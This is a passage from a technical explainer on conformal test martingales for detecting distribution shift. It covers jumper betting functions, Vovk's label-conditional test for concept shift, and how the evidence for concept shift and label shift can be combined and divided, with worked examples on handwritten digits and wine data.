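| After p = 0.20 | 0.605 | 0.333 | 0.141 | 1.079 |
| After p = 0.05 | 0.874 | 0.334 | 0.079 | 1.286 |

The first p-value leaves the total unchanged, because one account gains what the other loses. After that, the account that gained holds more money, so the bettor's combined bet favors small p-values. The final capital of 1.29 is well below the 2.64 from betting everything on e = −1, but making that bet required knowing the right direction in advance.

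Pooling matters most when the direction changes. Without it, a long period of mostly small p-values would leave account 1 almost empty, and the bettor would have almost nothing to bet when large p-values became common instead. With pooling, every account has at least J/3 of the total capital before each bet, and an account that keeps winning gives up less than 1% of its money at each step.

The name "Jumper" comes from an equivalent description, in which an imaginary gambler keeps the same value of e with probability 1 − J and picks a new value at random with probability J. The capital is the average over all the sequences of bets the gambler could make. Vovk's *Testing for concept shift online* describes the method this way but uses only the bets −1 and 1, with J = 0.1. Its jumping rule misprints the probability of picking a new value as 1 − J instead of J, which makes the two probabilities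 add up to 1.8.

The bettor can still hold back without e = 0, since equal amounts on −1 and 1 cancel exactly. Hallberg Szabadváry describes a version with five bets (−1, −½, 0, ½ and 1) and reports that the result does not depend heavily on this choice.

### What a straight line misses

All these versions respond to the average of the p-values. If the p-values spread out symmetrically towards 0 and 1, their average stays at 0.5 and the Simple Jumper gains nothing. For example, p-values that alternate between 0.05 and 0.95 are obviously not random, yet each pair multiplies the capital in either betting account by 1.45 × 0.55, or about 0.80. The Simple Jumper also fails to detect p-values that bunch around 0.5, because every bet then multiplies the capital by a number close to 1.

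A real change could produce such a pattern. Suppose the score is a predictor's signed error (the true value minus the prediction), and after a change the predictor makes larger errors in both directions. The newest examples then tend to rank near the top or bottom of the list, so their p-values spread evenly toward 0 and 1.

Hallberg Szabadváry's Legendre Jumper replaces the straight line with a Legendre polynomial, one of a standard family of curves with one for each degree. On the interval from 0 to 1, the degree 1 polynomial is the line 2p − 1 and the degree 2 polynomial is the parabola 6p² − 6p + 1. Every polynomial P(p) of degree 1 or higher averages zero over the interval, so 1 + e × P(p) is a fair bet if e is close enough to 0 that the bet never goes negative. The paper uses e = −½, −¼, 0, ¼ and ½. With degree 1, the method is the same as the five-bet Simple Jumper.

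With the parabola and e = ½, p-values of 0.05 and 0.95 each multiply the capital by about 1.36, so together they increase it by 84%, whereas the straight-line bettor lost 20% on the same pair. With e = −½, a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the capital by 1.25. Hallberg Szabadváry checked this on artificial p-values that averaged 0.5 but clustered near both ends. The capital fell with the straight line (degree 1) and grew exponentially with the parabola (degree 2).

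Betting on the parabola alone would miss changes in the average, so the paper also multiplies curves of different degrees together. Each combination of bets needs its own account, so five bets at each of four degrees require 625 accounts. The money that the bettor redistributes before each example is split among all of them, and little reaches the combination that has just become the right one. To avoid this, the paper's variational version runs a separate jumper for each degree and combines only their current average bets. With three degrees, this takes 15 accounts instead of 125.

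Hallberg Szabadváry compared these methods on the Wine Quality dataset, which has chemical measurements and quality ratings for 1,599 red and 4,898 white wines. The score was the ratio of nearest-neighbour distances described earlier, with quality as the label. The first 1,599 wines served only for comparison, and the bettors bet on the remaining 4,898. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of their final capital, so 2 means 100.

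| Order of the wines | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degrees 1 and 2 | Degrees 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | −8.4 | −6.1 | −4.4 | −14.6 | −19.1 |
| Red, then white | 39.4 | 10.4 | 1.1 | 49.8 | 49.3 |
| White, then red | 32.4 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 37.7 | 38.3 |
| Original file | 56.2 | 15.8 | 19.9 | 72.0 | 88.9 |

The last two columns use the variational version. Most of the evidence comes from degree 1, so the change mainly moved the average p-value. Adding degree 2 multiplied the final capital by about 10⁵ to 10¹⁶, and degree 3 added little except in the file's original order. That order also has the reds first, but the wines within each colour are not shuffled. The extra capital there suggests that the order within each colour is informative too.

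The losses on shuffled wines in the top row are large, although Hallberg Szabadváry describes them as slight. A value of −8.4 means that the degree 1 bettor's capital fell to about four billionths of its starting value. If a change came at that point, this bettor would have to multiply its remaining capital by about 25 billion to reach 100, and the three-degree bettor would have to multiply its capital by 10²¹. More flexible bets therefore lose more capital during a long period without change.

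To address this, Hallberg Szabadváry divides the starting capital equally among five jumpers with different values of J, from 0.0001 to 1. With J = 1, the bettor redistributes everything before each example, so the bets always cancel and that fifth of the capital never changes. The total can therefore never fall below 0.2, but to reach 100, the other four jumpers must still make the money from whatever they have left. The benefit comes from redistributing at several speeds at once. In the original order, the three-degree version of this mixture reached about 10¹⁰⁰, compared with 10⁸⁹ when J was fixed at 0.01.

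A larger final fortune also doesn't necessarily mean a much earlier alarm. In a second experiment, Hallberg Szabadváry trained a predictor on white wines and then switched the stream to reds, with 3,000 runs for each method. At a threshold of 100, the median alarm came after 86 reds with degree 1 and after 83 with degrees 1 and 2. At a threshold of a million, it came after 165 and 141 reds, respectively. The score was the absolute prediction error, so larger errors in either direction pushed the p-values the same way, which a straight line (degree 1) can already detect. The Legendre Jumper should have more of an advantage with signed errors, but the paper doesn't test this, and all its real data come from one dataset.

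### What an alarm leaves open

A large capital is evidence only against exchangeability. Vovk notes that tests of this kind may detect either label shift or concept shift. In the wine experiment, for example, we can't tell from a capital of 10³⁹ whether wines of a given quality differ chemically between the two colours or whether the colours have different shares of good and bad wines.

With some scores, no betting function could distinguish the two shifts. Suppose the score in the crossbar stream depends only on whether a digit has a bar. If 7s go from 50% to 75% of the stream and neither digit's appearance changes, the share of barred digits rises from 11% to 15.5%. If the digits stay equally common but the share of 1s with a bar rises from 2% to 11%, the overall share also rises to 15.5%. The p-values depend only on the sequence of barred and plain digits, which has the same distribution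 in both cases.

Giving the score access to the labels does not solve the problem. Suppose the score is the distance from each digit to the nearest other digit of its own class, and 1s are so alike that every 1 has a smaller distance than any 7. While the digits are equally common, the 7s get the p-values below 0.5 and the 1s get those above. If 7s then become 75% of the stream but neither class changes in appearance, three quarters of the new p-values fall below 0.5 at first, and a bettor with e = −1 typically gains about 9% per example.

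Exchangeability can also fail without either shift. If each writer's digits arrive together, neighbouring examples resemble each other more than distant ones do, and the capital may grow even though the overall mix of writers, digits and styles stays the same from month to month.

The false evidence in the example with 75% 7s arises because the ranking compares 7s with 1s, so a change in how common the digits are changes the ranks. Ranking each new 7 only among the 7s would remove that effect.

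## How is the test made to respond to concept shift alone?

Vovk's test for concept shift keeps the scores and bets of the ordinary test and changes only the ranking. When a new 7 arrives, the test ranks its score among the scores of the 7s and leaves out every other digit. If yₙ is the label of the newest example, its label-conditional p-value is

pₙ = (#{i : yᵢ = yₙ and αᵢ < αₙ} + θₙ × #{i : yᵢ = yₙ and αᵢ = αₙ}) / #{i : yᵢ = yₙ}

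The symbols mean the same as before, but the denominator is now the number of examples with that label so far. We call the earlier p-value, which ranks an example among all n, the pooled p-value.

### Eight 1s and three 7s

Suppose the score depends only on the image, as the digit's width does. Eight 1s have arrived with scores from 1 to 8, and three 7s with scores of 11, 12 and 13. A new 7 scores 12.5, which is ordinary for a 7, and θ happens to be 0.5. All eight 1s and two of the 7s score lower, so the pooled p-value is 10.5/12 = 0.875. Among the four 7s alone, the p-value is 2.5/4 = 0.625.

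A single p-value of 0.875 means little, but every ordinary 7 scores above all eight 1s, so a run of 7s produces a run of high pooled p-values. For simplicity, suppose that only 7s arrive from here on, each with a label-conditional p-value of exactly 0.5. Once there are k 7s, the latest has a pooled p-value of (8 + k/2)/(8 + k), so a bettor with e = 1 multiplies the capital by 1 + 4/(8 + k).

| New 7s so far | Latest pooled p-value | Capital, pooled | Latest label-conditional p-value | Capital, label-conditional |
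|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 9.3 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 38 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 109 | 0.50 | 1 |

After 30 ordinary 7s, the pooled test raises an alarm at a threshold of 100, although 7s look the same as before. The alarm is correct about exchangeability, since such a long run of 7s is good evidence that the digits are not arriving in random order, but it has nothing to do with concept shift. In a real run, the label-conditional p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone betting against that even spread would tend to lose money slowly.

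Pooled ranking doesn't reliably detect label shift either. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) ran ordinary conformal test martingales on streams where only the class proportions changed. When the change came early in deployment, a large fraction of the runs missed it.

Now suppose the 7 after the one that scored 12.5 comes from a new scanner and scores 20. With θ at 0.5 again, its pooled p-value is 12.5/13 = 0.96, not much higher than the 0.875 of the ordinary 7 before it. Its label-conditional p-value is 4.5/5 = 0.90, compared with 0.625 for the ordinary 7. If more 7s arrive from the same scanner, they will at first also rank near the top of the 7s, and the label-conditional bettor will begin to make money.

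### Reordering within a class

The null hypothesis of this test is label-conditional exchangeability, which is weaker than exchangeability. It says that, with the labels held in place, inputs of the same class can trade places without changing the probability. In symbols,

P(Y₁ = y₁, …, Yₙ = yₙ, X₁ ∈ E₁, …, Xₙ ∈ Eₙ) = P(Y₁ = y₁, …, Yₙ = yₙ, X_π(1) ∈ E₁, …, X_π(n) ∈ Eₙ)

for all labels y₁, …, yₙ, all sets of inputs E₁, …, Eₙ, and every reordering π that matches each position with one that has the same label. For example, suppose four digits arrive with the labels 7, 1, 7, 1 and the images A, B, C, D. Images A and C can trade places, and so can B and D, which gives four arrangements that must be equally probable. Exchangeability would require the same of all 24 orderings of the four labelled images.

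If the images of each class are independent draws from an unchanging P(X|Y), the stream is label-conditionally exchangeable however the labels are generated. The labels may become more or less common, alternate, or depend on one another. Vovk's example is a letter written by hand in English, where "u" almost always follows "q". The characters in the text are far from independent, but the writer's "a"s may well be interchangeable, even for someone who knows the whole text. He traces the idea to de Finetti, who in 1938 studied a more general property called partial exchangeability.

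Vovk states in Proposition 1 of his paper that if the stream is label-conditionally exchangeable, and the θs are independent and uniform, then the label-conditional p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. He cites a textbook for the proof, but a reader can follow the reasoning by working backwards through the stream, as he does for a related theorem.

Suppose an observer knows every label and which images belong to each class, but not the order in which the images of a class arrived. If the last example is a 7, each of the 7s is equally likely to have come last, so the last p-value is uniform, as in the ordinary test. The observer then learns which 7 came last. This fixes the last p-value but gives no information about the order of the other images. If the example before it is a 1, each of the 1s is equally likely to be that example, so its p-value is uniform too,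 whatever the last p-value was. The same argument applies to each earlier example, back to the first.

The observer knew all the labels from the start, so the result holds for every possible sequence of labels and doesn't depend on P(Y). By Ville's inequality, a bettor against these p-values therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a capital of 100, even if 7s suddenly go from rare to common.

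Label-conditional exchangeability can also fail without concept shift. In joined-up writing, a "u" after a "q" may begin with a different stroke from a "u" after a "b". If the writer then quotes a passage full of "q"s, the "u"s in it will look unusual as a group, and the capital may grow although the handwriting has not changed. Grouping examples by writer can set off this test as well as the ordinary one, because the new ranking removes the influence of the labels but not that of the order in which writers arrive.

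### Why the score can't do this by itself

Pooled ranking responds to label shift even when the score uses the labels, as with the distance to the nearest digit of the same class, because some classes are more varied than others. It would be safe only if the scores had the same distribution in every class. Label-conditional ranking, which ranks each score within its own class, removes these differences between classes for any score. For example, a score of 12.5 becomes "slightly above the middle for a 7". Vovk tried both rankings with the same label-using score on a set of postal digits, and the capital ended above 10¹⁸ with the pooled ranking and at about 10¹⁰ with the label-conditional one.

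A description of a method therefore has to specify the ranking as well as the score. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses the distance to the nearest example with the same label as its score. Majumdar calls this score "label-conditioned", but that term does not specify the ranking. His p-value formula for concept shift shows that he uses Vovk's ranking, since both the numerator and the denominator count only examples with the same label.

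Majumdar uses the test to train a network rather than to raise an alarm. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the labels in the training data, even one that later stops working. He keeps the training examples in the order they were collected and adds a penalty that increases with the bettor's capital. The network then has to find features that predict the labels and whose distribution within each class stays steady throughout the data. Ranks change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient for training, so he replaces them with smooth approximations.

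In Majumdar's simplest experiment, each input consists of two numbers. The sign of the first gives the right label 75% of the time throughout. The sign of the second is right every time at the start of training but only 70% of the time by the end. It averages 85%, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way relies more on the second number. In the test data, the second number's sign is right only 10% of the time, and that classifier's accuracy falls sharply. Majumdar reports that his method relies almost entirely on the first number and comes close to 75% accuracy on the test data, the best any classifier can do without the second number.

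The results in his appendix make this less certain. He varies three settings, with five training runs for each value, and the average test success ranges from 51% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. The settings he lists for the main experiment appear to average 63% there. He describes the method as sensitive to the amount of smoothing in the ranks and fairly insensitive to the other two settings, but the results vary at least as much with those two. With only five runs for each value, some of this variation may be chance.

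The second experiment uses MNIST images coloured red or green, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. The colour matches the label for 90% of the images in the first half of the training data, 60% in the second half and 10% in the test data. Majumdar's method did about as well as invariant risk minimization, an earlier technique that requires the user to specify where the first half ends. In the third experiment, a simulated robot learned from 300 demonstrations how to put a block into a bowl, and the colours of the table and bowl changed twice during the demonstrations. That is a covariate shift, so he used the pooled ranking without labels, and the robot performed much better with new colours than one trained in the ordinary way.

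Majumdar acknowledges that a network may learn features that fool this detector but not another. Small capital shows only that the bettor found nothing to exploit in that particular score.

### Choosing the score

As with the ordinary test, a poorly chosen score can't cause extra false alarms, but it can make the test miss a real change. For example, if the score depends only on whether a digit has a bar, and the 7s begin to lean left, the p-values stay uniform.

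The revised version of Vovk's paper uses a nearest-neighbour distance that ignores the labels, but the test can still detect concept shift because the ranking uses them. Vovk reports that the distance to the nearest image of the same class gives similar and usually slightly better results. Its advantage could be larger when one class starts to resemble another. For example, a 1 that has acquired a crossbar may be close to some 7, so its nearest-neighbour distance is ordinary even though its distance to the nearest earlier 1 is unusually large.

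Dividing the distance to another class by the distance to the same class should give a score that reacts even more strongly to barred 1s, since the first distance shrinks while the second grows. But this ratio could miss a new scanner that increases both distances in the same proportion. Vovk started with this ratio in the first version of the paper, and the label-conditional capital on the postal digits grew much larger when he dropped the distance to the other class. The best score therefore depends on the change, and a developer usually has to choose a score before seeing the change.

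Trying four scores and reporting only the one that made the most money gives four chances of a false alarm. Dividing the starting capital equally among four bettors, one for each score, avoids this, because the total is still the capital of a fair game. If the other three win little, the best bettor has to multiply its share by about 400 before the total reaches 100.

Vovk's theory also allows a wider range of scores than the ordinary test does. A score only has to be symmetric under reorderings that leave the labels in place, so it can use the order in which the labels arrived. His experiments don't use scores of this kind.

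### Rare classes

Ranking within a class also leaves fewer examples to compare. If one example in 1,000 belongs to a class, only about ten members have arrived after 10,000 examples. Even if the tenth ranks first among them, its p-value can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1, depending on θ. The first member of a class has no earlier members to be compared with, so its p-value is θ.

These coarse p-values are still uniform, so the limit on false alarms holds. The evidence is weaker, though, by an amount that depends on the bet. With the power bets that Hennhöfer and colleagues include in their software, and ε = 0.5, the lowest of k scores multiplies the capital by √k on average, which is 20 when k is 400 but only 2 when k is 4. For the straight line with e = −1, the average factor is 1.5 − 1/(2k), which is 1.499 when k is 400 and 1.375 when k is 4. The straight line can't gain much from one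 very strange example, so it loses little when the class is small.

θ has a large effect in a small class, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version of the ordinary test that does without it, using betting functions that never increase with p. However, without θ, the p-value of the kth member of a class is one of 1/k, 2/k, …, 1, and these values average 0.5 + 1/(2k). A bettor with e = −1 would therefore lose an average of 1/(2k) of the capital on the kth bet, even if nothing had changed. Over the first ten members of a class, the average loss would be 82%, compared with zero when θ is used.

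A simpler precaution is not to bet on a class until it has, say, 20 members. This is allowed because the p-values are uniform whatever the labels are, so the bettor may look at the label of a new example before deciding how much to bet.

A related problem arises in conformal prediction when a class is rare. A conformal predictor gives a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If 1% of chemical compounds are active against some target, a predictor could leave out the true label for every active compound and still be right for 99% of compounds overall. *Excape WP1. Conformal Predictors*, by Toccaceli, Nouretdinov and colleagues, applies the Mondrian predictor, whose guarantee holds for each class separately, to data of this kind. That guarantee depends on each class continuing to look the same. Vovk points out that predictors of this type need retraining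 after a concept shift in a Y→X domain.

### One class among ten

So far, one bettor has used the p-values of all the classes. If only the 7s change, nine out of ten p-values remain uniform, and the bettor tends to lose money on those. In the most favourable case, every changed 7 scores above all the old ones, and there are so many old ones that its p-value is practically 1. With e = 1, each 7 then multiplies the capital by 1.5, and each of the nine other digits typically multiplies it by about 0.956. Together, the ten digits multiply it by 1.5 × 0.956⁹, which is almost exactly 1, so the bettor gains nothing even in this case.

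Smaller bets help because losses on uniform p-values shrink faster than gains on the 7s. With e = 0.5, the capital grows by a factor of about 1.14 every ten digits and reaches 100 after about 360 digits. Betting only on the 7s with e = 1 would reach 100 after twelve 7s, or about 120 digits, but nobody knows in advance which class will shift.

The solution is to give each class its own bettor with a tenth of the starting capital. To see that this is valid, let S₀, …, S₉ be the capitals of the ten bettors, each scaled to start at 1, and let the total be

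S = (S₀ + S₁ + … + S₉)/10

Suppose that no class changes. If the next digit is a 7, only S₇ can change. By the argument for Proposition 1, the next p-value is uniform whatever the labels and the earlier p-values are, so the expected value of S₇ after the bet equals its present value. The same is true of the total S, and the reasoning applies to any other digit. The total is therefore a martingale that starts at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The shares can be unequal, as long as the developer sets them in advance and they add up to 1. Liu and colleagues use the same principle to combine bettors who start at different times.

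This also makes it possible to monitor ten digits separately without ten times the risk of a false alarm. One could raise an alarm when any single class reaches 1,000. Each class then has at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, so the overall risk is at most 1%. Raising the alarm when the total reaches 100 is at least as quick, because the total is already at least 100 by the time any class reaches 1,000.

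If every class changes at once, as with a new scanner, separate bettors are slower because each has to build up evidence from a tenth of the digits. A developer who expects both kinds of change can give half the capital to a single bettor for all classes and divide the other half among the ten separate bettors. The table gives the approximate number of digits needed to reach 100 in the same favourable case, if all the bettors are set in advance to bet on high p-values.

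| How the capital is used | Only the 7s change | All ten digits change |
|---|---|---|
| One bettor, e = 1 | no typical gain | 12 |
| One bettor, e = 0.5 | 360 | 21 |
| Ten bettors, e = 1 | 180 | 115 |
| Half on one bettor, half on ten, e = 1 | 190 | 14 |

The mixed version is close to the best in both columns. Real bettors don't know the direction in advance and would probably use a Simple Jumper for each class, so actual numbers would be higher. Majumdar's method involves the same choice. Formally, he requires each class to pass the detector on its own, but his practical version combines the p-values of all classes in one capital, which matters less with only two classes.

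Keeping a separate capital for each class also helps to identify what has changed, because a developer can see which one grew. *WATCH* (2025) mentions work by Hindy and colleagues that ran several conformal test martingales on different sets of features for diagnosis. If the 1s are still interchangeable with one another given all the images of 7s, a change in the 7s can't create false evidence against the 1s. This holds even if the score measures distances between the two classes, because the test recalculates the scores of all the 1s with the same 7s each time it ranks a new 1.

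### Features other than the label

Y can be something other than the label that the classifier predicts. Vovk points out that the method works with any feature of an example that takes finitely many values. He cites a person's sex, which an analyst may want to hold fixed without modelling how it varies. The test then ranks women only against women and men only against men, so a change in the proportion of women does not affect the p-values.

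If a hospital moves its departments to a new scanner one at a time, the feature could be the combination of diagnosis and scanner. The test would then compare each tumour image only with images of the same diagnosis from the same scanner. The gradual move would leave the p-values uniform, but a fault developing in either scanner could still raise an alarm. Similarly, in mobile phone fraud detection, the feature could combine the label "legitimate" or "fraudulent" with the type of customer, so that growth in one customer group would not look like a change in how legitimate customers behave.

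Each added feature divides the examples into smaller groups. Ten digits and five scanners make 50 groups, and the first few p-values in each group are uninformative. If a feature has a different value for every example, every p-value equals θ and the test can't detect anything.

Grouping by a feature can also hide the change the developer wants to find. Suppose the test for the crossbar stream ranks barred 1s only among barred 1s and plain 1s only among plain 1s. If the share of barred 1s then rises from 2% to 20%, only the sizes of the two groups change, and the p-values stay uniform.

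## Can the evidence be divided between concept shift and label shift?

The label-conditional test is designed not to detect changes in how common the classes are. A developer may want to know about those too, so Vovk adds a companion test for label shift. If the whole stream is exchangeable, the two tests' capitals can be multiplied, and their product is a valid test of exchangeability that splits exactly into a concept-shift factor and a label-shift factor.

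### A score shared by the whole class

The companion test needs a label conformity score, a symmetric score that is equal for all examples of a class. Any other score can be converted into one by replacing each example's score with the median for its class, so that every 7 gets the median score of the 7s. The test then uses the pooled formula to rank the newest example among all n examples.

The earlier stream had eight 1s with scores from 1 to 8 and three 7s with scores of 11, 12 and 13. When a 7 with a score of 12.5 arrives, the medians are 4.5 for the 1s and 12.25 for the 7s. The new 7 ranks above all eight 1s and ties with all four 7s, counting itself, so its label p-value is (8 + 4θ)/12, which is between 0.67 and 1. A 7 from the new scanner with a score of 20 would get the same p-value, because the order of the two medians would not change.

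Each class thus has its own interval, whose length equals the class's share of the examples so far, and θ alone determines where in that interval a p-value falls. If 7s become more common, too many p-values fall in their interval, and a bettor can profit. Vovk attributes the relatively wide swings of the label capital in his experiment to these ties, which give θ its large role.

The choice of score matters here as well. In the crossbar stream, most 1s and most 7s have no bar. If the underlying score is 1 for a bar and 0 for no bar, both medians are 0, so every example ties with every other and the test can't detect anything. The first version of Vovk's paper used the class mean, which would give the two digits different scores (0.02 for 1s and 0.20 for 7s). Another option is a score that depends on the label alone, such as the digit's value. *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*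 (2021) uses such a score for streams of 0s and 1s.

### Revealing the stream backwards

Let Pₙ be the label-conditional p-value of the nth example and P′ₙ its label p-value, computed with separate random numbers θₙ and θ′ₙ. Vovk proves (Theorem 2) that if the stream is exchangeable, the p-values in the interleaved sequence P₁, P′₁, P₂, P′₂, … are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They are independent even though Pₙ and P′ₙ come from the same example and may use the same underlying score.

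The proof works backwards, as for Proposition 1, but reveals each example in two stages. Suppose the stream consists of two 1s, A and B, and two 7s, C and D, which arrived in the order B, C, A, D. The score is the digit's width, which increases from A to D, and the label score is the class median. An observer knows the four digits but not their order, and learns the order one fact at a time, together with the random number for each p-value.

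| What the observer learns | P-value this settles | Where it could have fallen |
|---|---|---|
| The fourth digit is a 7 | P′₄ = (2 + 2θ′₄)/4 | Lower half for a 1, upper half for a 7, equally likely |
| It is D | P₄ = (1 + θ₄)/2 | Lower half for C, upper half for D, equally likely |
| The third digit is a 1 | P′₃ = 2θ′₃/3 | Lower two thirds for a 1 (probability 2/3), upper third for a 7 (1/3) |
| It is A | P₃ = θ₃/2 | Lower half for A, upper half for B, equally likely |
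| The second digit is a 7 | P′₂ = (1 + θ′₂)/2 | Lower half for a 1, upper half for a 7, equally likely |
| It is C | P₂ = θ₂ | Anywhere, since C is the only 7 left |

For the first digit, each p-value equals its random number. In every row, the p-value is uniform given everything in the rows above it. Learning that the fourth digit is a 7 determines P′₄, but C and D are still equally likely, so P₄ remains uniform. Learning that this digit is D determines P₄ and gives no information about the order of the other three. The probability that all the p-values fall below any chosen limits is therefore the product of those limits, so the p-values are independent and uniform.

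The pooled p-value of the ordinary test can't replace P′. For the fourth digit, a pooled p-value above 0.75 could come only from D, which would put P₄ above 0.5. Multiplying the capitals of those two tests would count the same unusually wide 7 twice.

### Multiplying the capitals

Let S be the capital of the concept bettor and S′ that of the label bettor, and let f and f′ be their next betting functions, which depend only on earlier p-values. Because Pₙ and P′ₙ are independent of each other and of the past, the expected product after the next example is

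E[SₙS′ₙ | earlier p-values] = Sₙ₋₁S′ₙ₋₁ × E[f(Pₙ)] × E[f′(P′ₙ)] = Sₙ₋₁S′ₙ₋₁

Both averages equal 1, so the product is a martingale that starts at 1 (Vovk's Corollary 3). One person could get the same result by betting a single fortune twice on every example, first on the label p-value and then on the label-conditional one. *E-values* (2019) gives the general rule that such factors can be multiplied if each averages at most 1 given the ones before it.

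If the concept capital is 50 and the label capital is 4, their product is 200. Under exchangeability, the chance that the product ever reaches 200 is at most 0.5%. The corresponding limits are 2% for the concept capital and 25% for the label capital. With a threshold of 100, the product is high enough to raise an alarm, but neither capital is on its own.

But that alarm would be evidence against exchangeability, and the evidence for concept shift is still only 50. The product can also hide a concept shift. If the concept capital is 1,000 and the label capital is 0.05, the product is only 50. A developer who cares mainly about concept shift should therefore set the alarm on the concept capital alone.

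Corollary 3 requires the concept-shift score to treat all examples symmetrically. Vovk's theory otherwise allows that score to use the order in which the labels arrived, but the backward argument then fails because the last digit would no longer determine its label-conditional p-value. The observer could learn something from that p-value about the order of the earlier labels. The restriction is unnecessary if the label score depends only on the label. The label p-values then depend only on the labels and random numbers, and the label-conditional p-values are uniform for every sequence of labels.

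The corollary also requires independent random numbers. If both tests use the same θ, their first p-values are identical, and two bettors with e = 1 have an average product of 1.083 after one example instead of 1. The nth example multiplies the average by only 1 + 1/(12n), so the average is about 2.25 after 10,000 examples. The chance that the product reaches 100 by then is therefore at most 2.25% instead of 1%. In the first version of his paper, Vovk reused the same random seed and argued that this hardly mattered. The calculation largely supports him for straight-line bets. The revised version sets the seed only once, which removes the problem.

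For most pairs of tests on the same data, the capitals cannot be multiplied. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) recommends averaging them when the dependence is unknown, which for capitals of 50 and 4 gives only 27. Choe and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* that even the average can fail if someone uses the data to decide when to look at it. They simulated independent 0s and 1s, with 30% 1s throughout, and read a conformal bettor's capital when five 0s in a row first appeared. Over 10,000 runs it averaged 1.39, although nothing had changed. The guarantee covers only decisions based on the p-values, so it no longer holds if a developer checks the capital because the images look odd.

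For the same reason, Corollary 3 does not cover the ten separate bettors from the previous section, who use the labels because each bets on one digit. Suppose 1s and 7s are equally common, but eight of the first ten digits happen to be 1s. For someone who knows this, the next label p-value has about a 56% chance of being above 8/11, instead of the 27% that a fair game requires. We can still safely monitor the ten bettors' total alongside the label capital and raise an alarm when either reaches 200, since each has at most a 0.5% chance of causing a false alarm.

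### When only one of the shifts occurs

Under a pure label shift, the concept capital keeps its full guarantee, because Proposition 1 holds for every sequence of labels. The label capital may grow, but it can also grow when P(Y) has not changed. For example, labels that alternate between 1 and 7 keep the same proportions but are not exchangeable, so a suitable bettor could profit. Vovk adopts "a wider understanding" of label shift for this part of his paper.

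Under a pure concept shift, the labels by themselves remain exchangeable, so the label capital is safe if its score depends only on the label. It may not be safe if the score is a class median or mean. For example, suppose each digit is independently a 1 or a 7 with equal probability, and a laboratory replaces its scanner after the first digit. Every image from the old scanner scores 1, and every image from the new one scores 2.

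If the first two digits have different labels, the second belongs to the class with the higher score, whichever digit it is, and its label p-value is (1 + θ′)/2. If they have the same label, the p-value is θ′. Each case has probability one half, so the average p-value is 0.625, and betting on large p-values gives an advantage even though P(Y) never changed. The effect should usually be small in a long stream whose class medians are far apart, because a few new images then can't change the order of the medians.

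A large label capital therefore proves a change in the labels only if the score uses nothing but the labels, or if P(X|Y) stays the same. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) similarly requires a fixed P(X|Y) to attribute a change in the inputs to label shift. The product has the weakest guarantee because either shift can make it grow. None of these capitals separates covariate shift from a change in P(Y|X). *WATCH* uses a different construction for that.

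### What the shares measure

Since the capitals multiply, their logarithms add. With capitals of 50 and 4, the base-10 logarithms are 1.70 and 0.60, so the concept bettor supplied 74% of the total. This figure describes the winnings of two particular bettors, not how much of the change was concept shift. *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024) points out that a conformal test martingale depends on both a conformity score and a betting rule, and changing either can change the shares.

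A measure of the change itself does exist. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between an old and a new distribution is the average, over new examples, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, use it to divide a change among causal mechanisms. In a Y→X domain, with P̃ for the new distribution, their formula becomes

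D(P̃(X,Y) ‖ P(X,Y)) = D(P̃(Y) ‖ P(Y)) + Σ P̃(y) × D(P̃(X|y) ‖ P(X|y))

where the sum runs over the classes. A mechanism that has not changed contributes zero.

Suppose 7s go from 50% to 75% of the crossbar stream while the share of 1s with a bar rises from 2% to 20%. The label part is 0.131 and the concept part is 0.25 × 0.298, or about 0.075, so concept shift makes up 36% of the change. The next table compares these values with the winnings of several bettors soon after the change in a long stream. The concept score is whether a digit has a bar, and the label score is the digit's value. The bettors' winnings are given as the average gain per digit in the natural logarithm of their capital.

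| | Concept | Label | Concept share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bettors use a straight line, e = 1 | −0.025 | 0.086 | None |
| Concept bettor uses the best function, label bettor a straight line | 0.033 | 0.086 | 28% |
| Both use the best function | 0.033 | 0.131 | 20% |
| KL divergence | 0.075 | 0.131 | 36% |

With straight-line betting functions, the concept bettor loses money even though a 1 is now ten times as likely to have a bar. Three quarters of the digits are unchanged 7s, and the bettor loses more on them than it gains on the 1s. The best function of the p-value does better but still gains less than half of the concept part, because the bettor does not know which p-values belong to 1s.

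According to a lemma in *Errata etc. for Algorithmic Learning in a Random World (second edition, 2022)* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2024), when the old and new distributions are known, no bettor's average logarithmic gain can exceed the KL divergence between them. Because this is only an upper limit, a small capital can greatly understate a shift. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) describes a conformal bettor that is optimal in the long run, but its score is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and a developer rarely knows that ratio before the change.

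Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence is hard to estimate directly when the data have many dimensions, as images do. The concept part also depends on the new class proportions. If 7s had stayed at 50%, the same change in the 1s would have contributed 0.149 instead of 0.075.

In Vovk's experiments, the shares changed with the choice of score. When he dropped the distance to the other class from his original ratio, the label capital on the postal digits shrank and the concept capital grew. Keeping the ratio but squaring the distance to the same class had a similar, smaller effect on both. Theorem 2 also allows the two tests to use different scores, so an analyst could pair the strongest concept score with the weakest label score, or the reverse, and report very different shares for the same stream.

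## What did the test find in scanned handwritten digits?

Vovk ran his tests on the USPS dataset, which contains handwritten digits from ZIP Codes on mail processed in Buffalo, New York. Each of its 9,298 images is a grid of 16 by 16 pixels with brightness values from −1 to 1. Researchers originally used the first 7,291 images to train classifiers and the last 2,007 to test them. Vovk joined the two parts into a single stream, so any difference between the old training images and the old test images would appear as a change about four fifths of the way through.

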